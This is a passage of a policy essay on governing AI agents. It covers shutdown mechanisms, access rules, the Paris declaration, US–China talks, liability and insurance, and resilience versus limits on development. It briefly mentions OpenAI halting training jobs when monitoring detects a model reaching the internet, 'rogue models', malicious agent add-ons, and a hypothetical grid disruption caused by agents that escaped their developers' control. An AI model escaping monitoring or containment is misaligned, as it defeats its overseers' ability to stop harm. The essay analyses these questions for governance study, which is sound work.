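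OpenAI has also tried to make emergencies less likely. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

Control Room covers OpenAI's research, and the company has separate arrangements for taking down its public services, so it could cut off customers' agents that depend on its servers. But this would not stop agents that use a competitor's model or a downloaded model, because they don't rely on OpenAI's servers. The Paris declaration has the same limit, because developers promised shutdown mechanisms only for operations "within their control".

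American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed security incidents (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). A law could require every developer to build a halt system, but that system could not stop downloaded models. Halting a popular model would also interrupt everyone who uses it for legitimate work, and some harm an agent has already caused, such as publishing private data, is irreversible.

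### Conditions of access

The ozone treaty's trade restrictions worked because countries outside it needed the members' markets. The European Union has similar power over AI developers that want European customers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out when the company would halt development of a dangerous model, is voluntary. But the EU's AI Act requires leading developers to have such a policy, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

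OpenAI has written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that the Act covers. This shows that the law influenced an American company's documentation, but it's harder to tell whether it changed the company's behaviour, because the new document overlaps with OpenAI's existing policy.

Access rules could also apply to individual agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn people and other agents not to deal with an agent that lacks certain safeguards, much as browsers warn about unencrypted websites. Registries where agents get new abilities could be another place to apply controls. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes the registry for OpenClaw, free software that people use to run their own agents. Anyone could publish an add-on there without permission, and one attack involved 1,184 malicious add-ons. Checking each add-on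 before publication could protect many users at once.

Ruan argues that existing frameworks from NIST, the European Union and others assume that an organization designs and supervises its agents, so they work less well when agents with different owners meet online. To measure what is missing, Ruan checked OpenClaw for 64 functions that a society needs according to the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and found at most 19% of them. This is weak evidence of danger, since the checklist includes categories such as "kinship and socialization" that have no obvious meaning for software. Like Bucknall and colleagues, Ruan also argues that rules are easier to introduce before habits are established.

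Access rules do little about agents that need nothing from whoever sets the rules. For instance, someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer can avoid both European sales rules and an official registry. The companies that control access also have commercial interests, so an online shop could block a competitor's shopping agent and call it a safety measure.

### Agreements between governments

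The Paris declaration, also called the Paris Call, resembles the Vienna Convention that preceded the ozone treaty. Those who signed it on 9 November 2026 promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to share information about serious incidents. Developers also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate".

Sources differ on who signed the Paris Call. Government.nl lists nine governments, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six governments and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

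Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the Paris declaration for lacking enforcement power. It sets no shared limits on risk, and companies lose nothing by staying out. Past treaties without enforcement give little reason to expect much from such promises. The Vienna Convention is a more hopeful comparison, because governments agreed on a procedure before they were ready to agree on limits. But that convention set rules for negotiating binding agreements, while the declaration only proposes to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

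Different groups of countries have also signed different texts. In September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, but France, which hosted the Paris meeting, did not join them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

The United States and China are discussing AI directly. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed its regulation at a summit in May 2026, and officials planned further talks for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that one aim was to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", Semafor reported. After a second summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents,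 according to Axios.

An incident channel between two governments could keep one from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose that agents of unknown origin disrupt one country's power grid. Before concluding that the disruption was deliberate, its officials could ask the other government whether a company there had lost control of a system. But the other government may not know, or may not want to reveal an accident that exposes a weakness. If it denies responsibility, the officials may not believe it.

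Semafor reports disagreement in the United States over whether talks with China are worthwhile. Even supporters are wary of trusting China, and some opponents think talks could backfire. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, warns that strategic competition could overshadow the talks and notes that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda, but it considers the Hugging Face incident a reason to keep talking.

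### Liability and insurance

Liability rules and insurance could ensure that someone can pay for the harm agents cause, as capital does for banks' losses. They can also make precautions worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can spend $2 million a year to reduce the annual chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, so the company would gain by taking it if it had to pay for the whole accident.

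A company with only $100 million can't lose more than that, however large the accident. The precaution therefore saves it only $500,000 a year, so it would rather take the risk. Compulsory insurance for the full $1 billion could correct this, if the insurer could check whether each company had taken the precaution and charge those that had $5 million a year less.

Liability rules are still developing. A revised European Union directive, which member countries had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for injuries and some property damage caused by defective software, including AI systems. It does not cover purely financial losses, which are among the more likely results of an agent's mistakes. In the Paris declaration, policymakers recognized that laws need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border harm, but they did not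 say who should pay.

Insurance may be hardest to get for the worst risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI claims from ordinary business liability policies. Insurers can cover car accidents cheaply because few drivers crash on the same day, but a fault in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Governments could cover losses above a certain amount, as some do for nuclear accidents, though this would encourage companies to take more risk. Liability also depends on knowing who owns an agent, so that the people it harms can sue the owner.

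### Resilience or limits on development?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on how people and organizations change than on what the technology can do. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Measures that build resilience include fixing software weaknesses quickly, keeping backups and requiring a second check on large payments.

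The main advantage of resilience is that it works regardless of who runs an agent. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whether the agent used a commercial model or a downloaded one. But millions of organizations would each have to adopt such precautions, and the slow spread of internet upgrades shows how long that can take. Those with the least money and expertise would probably act last.

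Others want to limit development itself. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far future systems can exceed human abilities. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, which makes this a collective-action problem. Like the ozone treaty's limits, the thresholds could change as knowledge improved.

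Limits on development could work through a chokepoint, because only a few companies can build the most capable models. But OpenAI has not specified where the first threshold would be or how a developer could pass it. It suggests tracking progress partly through *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text but doesn't directly measure how dangerous it is. Limits on new models also would not affect agents that already exist. OpenAI might benefit commercially from rules that slow its competitors, as DuPont expected to benefit from worldwide limits on CFCs. That is a reason to examine the details closely, though DuPont's support for limits still helped protect the ozone layer.

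The choice between the two approaches depends partly on how quickly serious harm could develop. If harm builds up over years, organizations can learn from early incidents and improve their defences. But if a new model could cause a disaster within days of its release, most organizations would not be ready, so a limit would have to be in place beforehand. Governments could do both, as they do in finance, where central banks prepare for panics and regulators restrict the risks banks can take.
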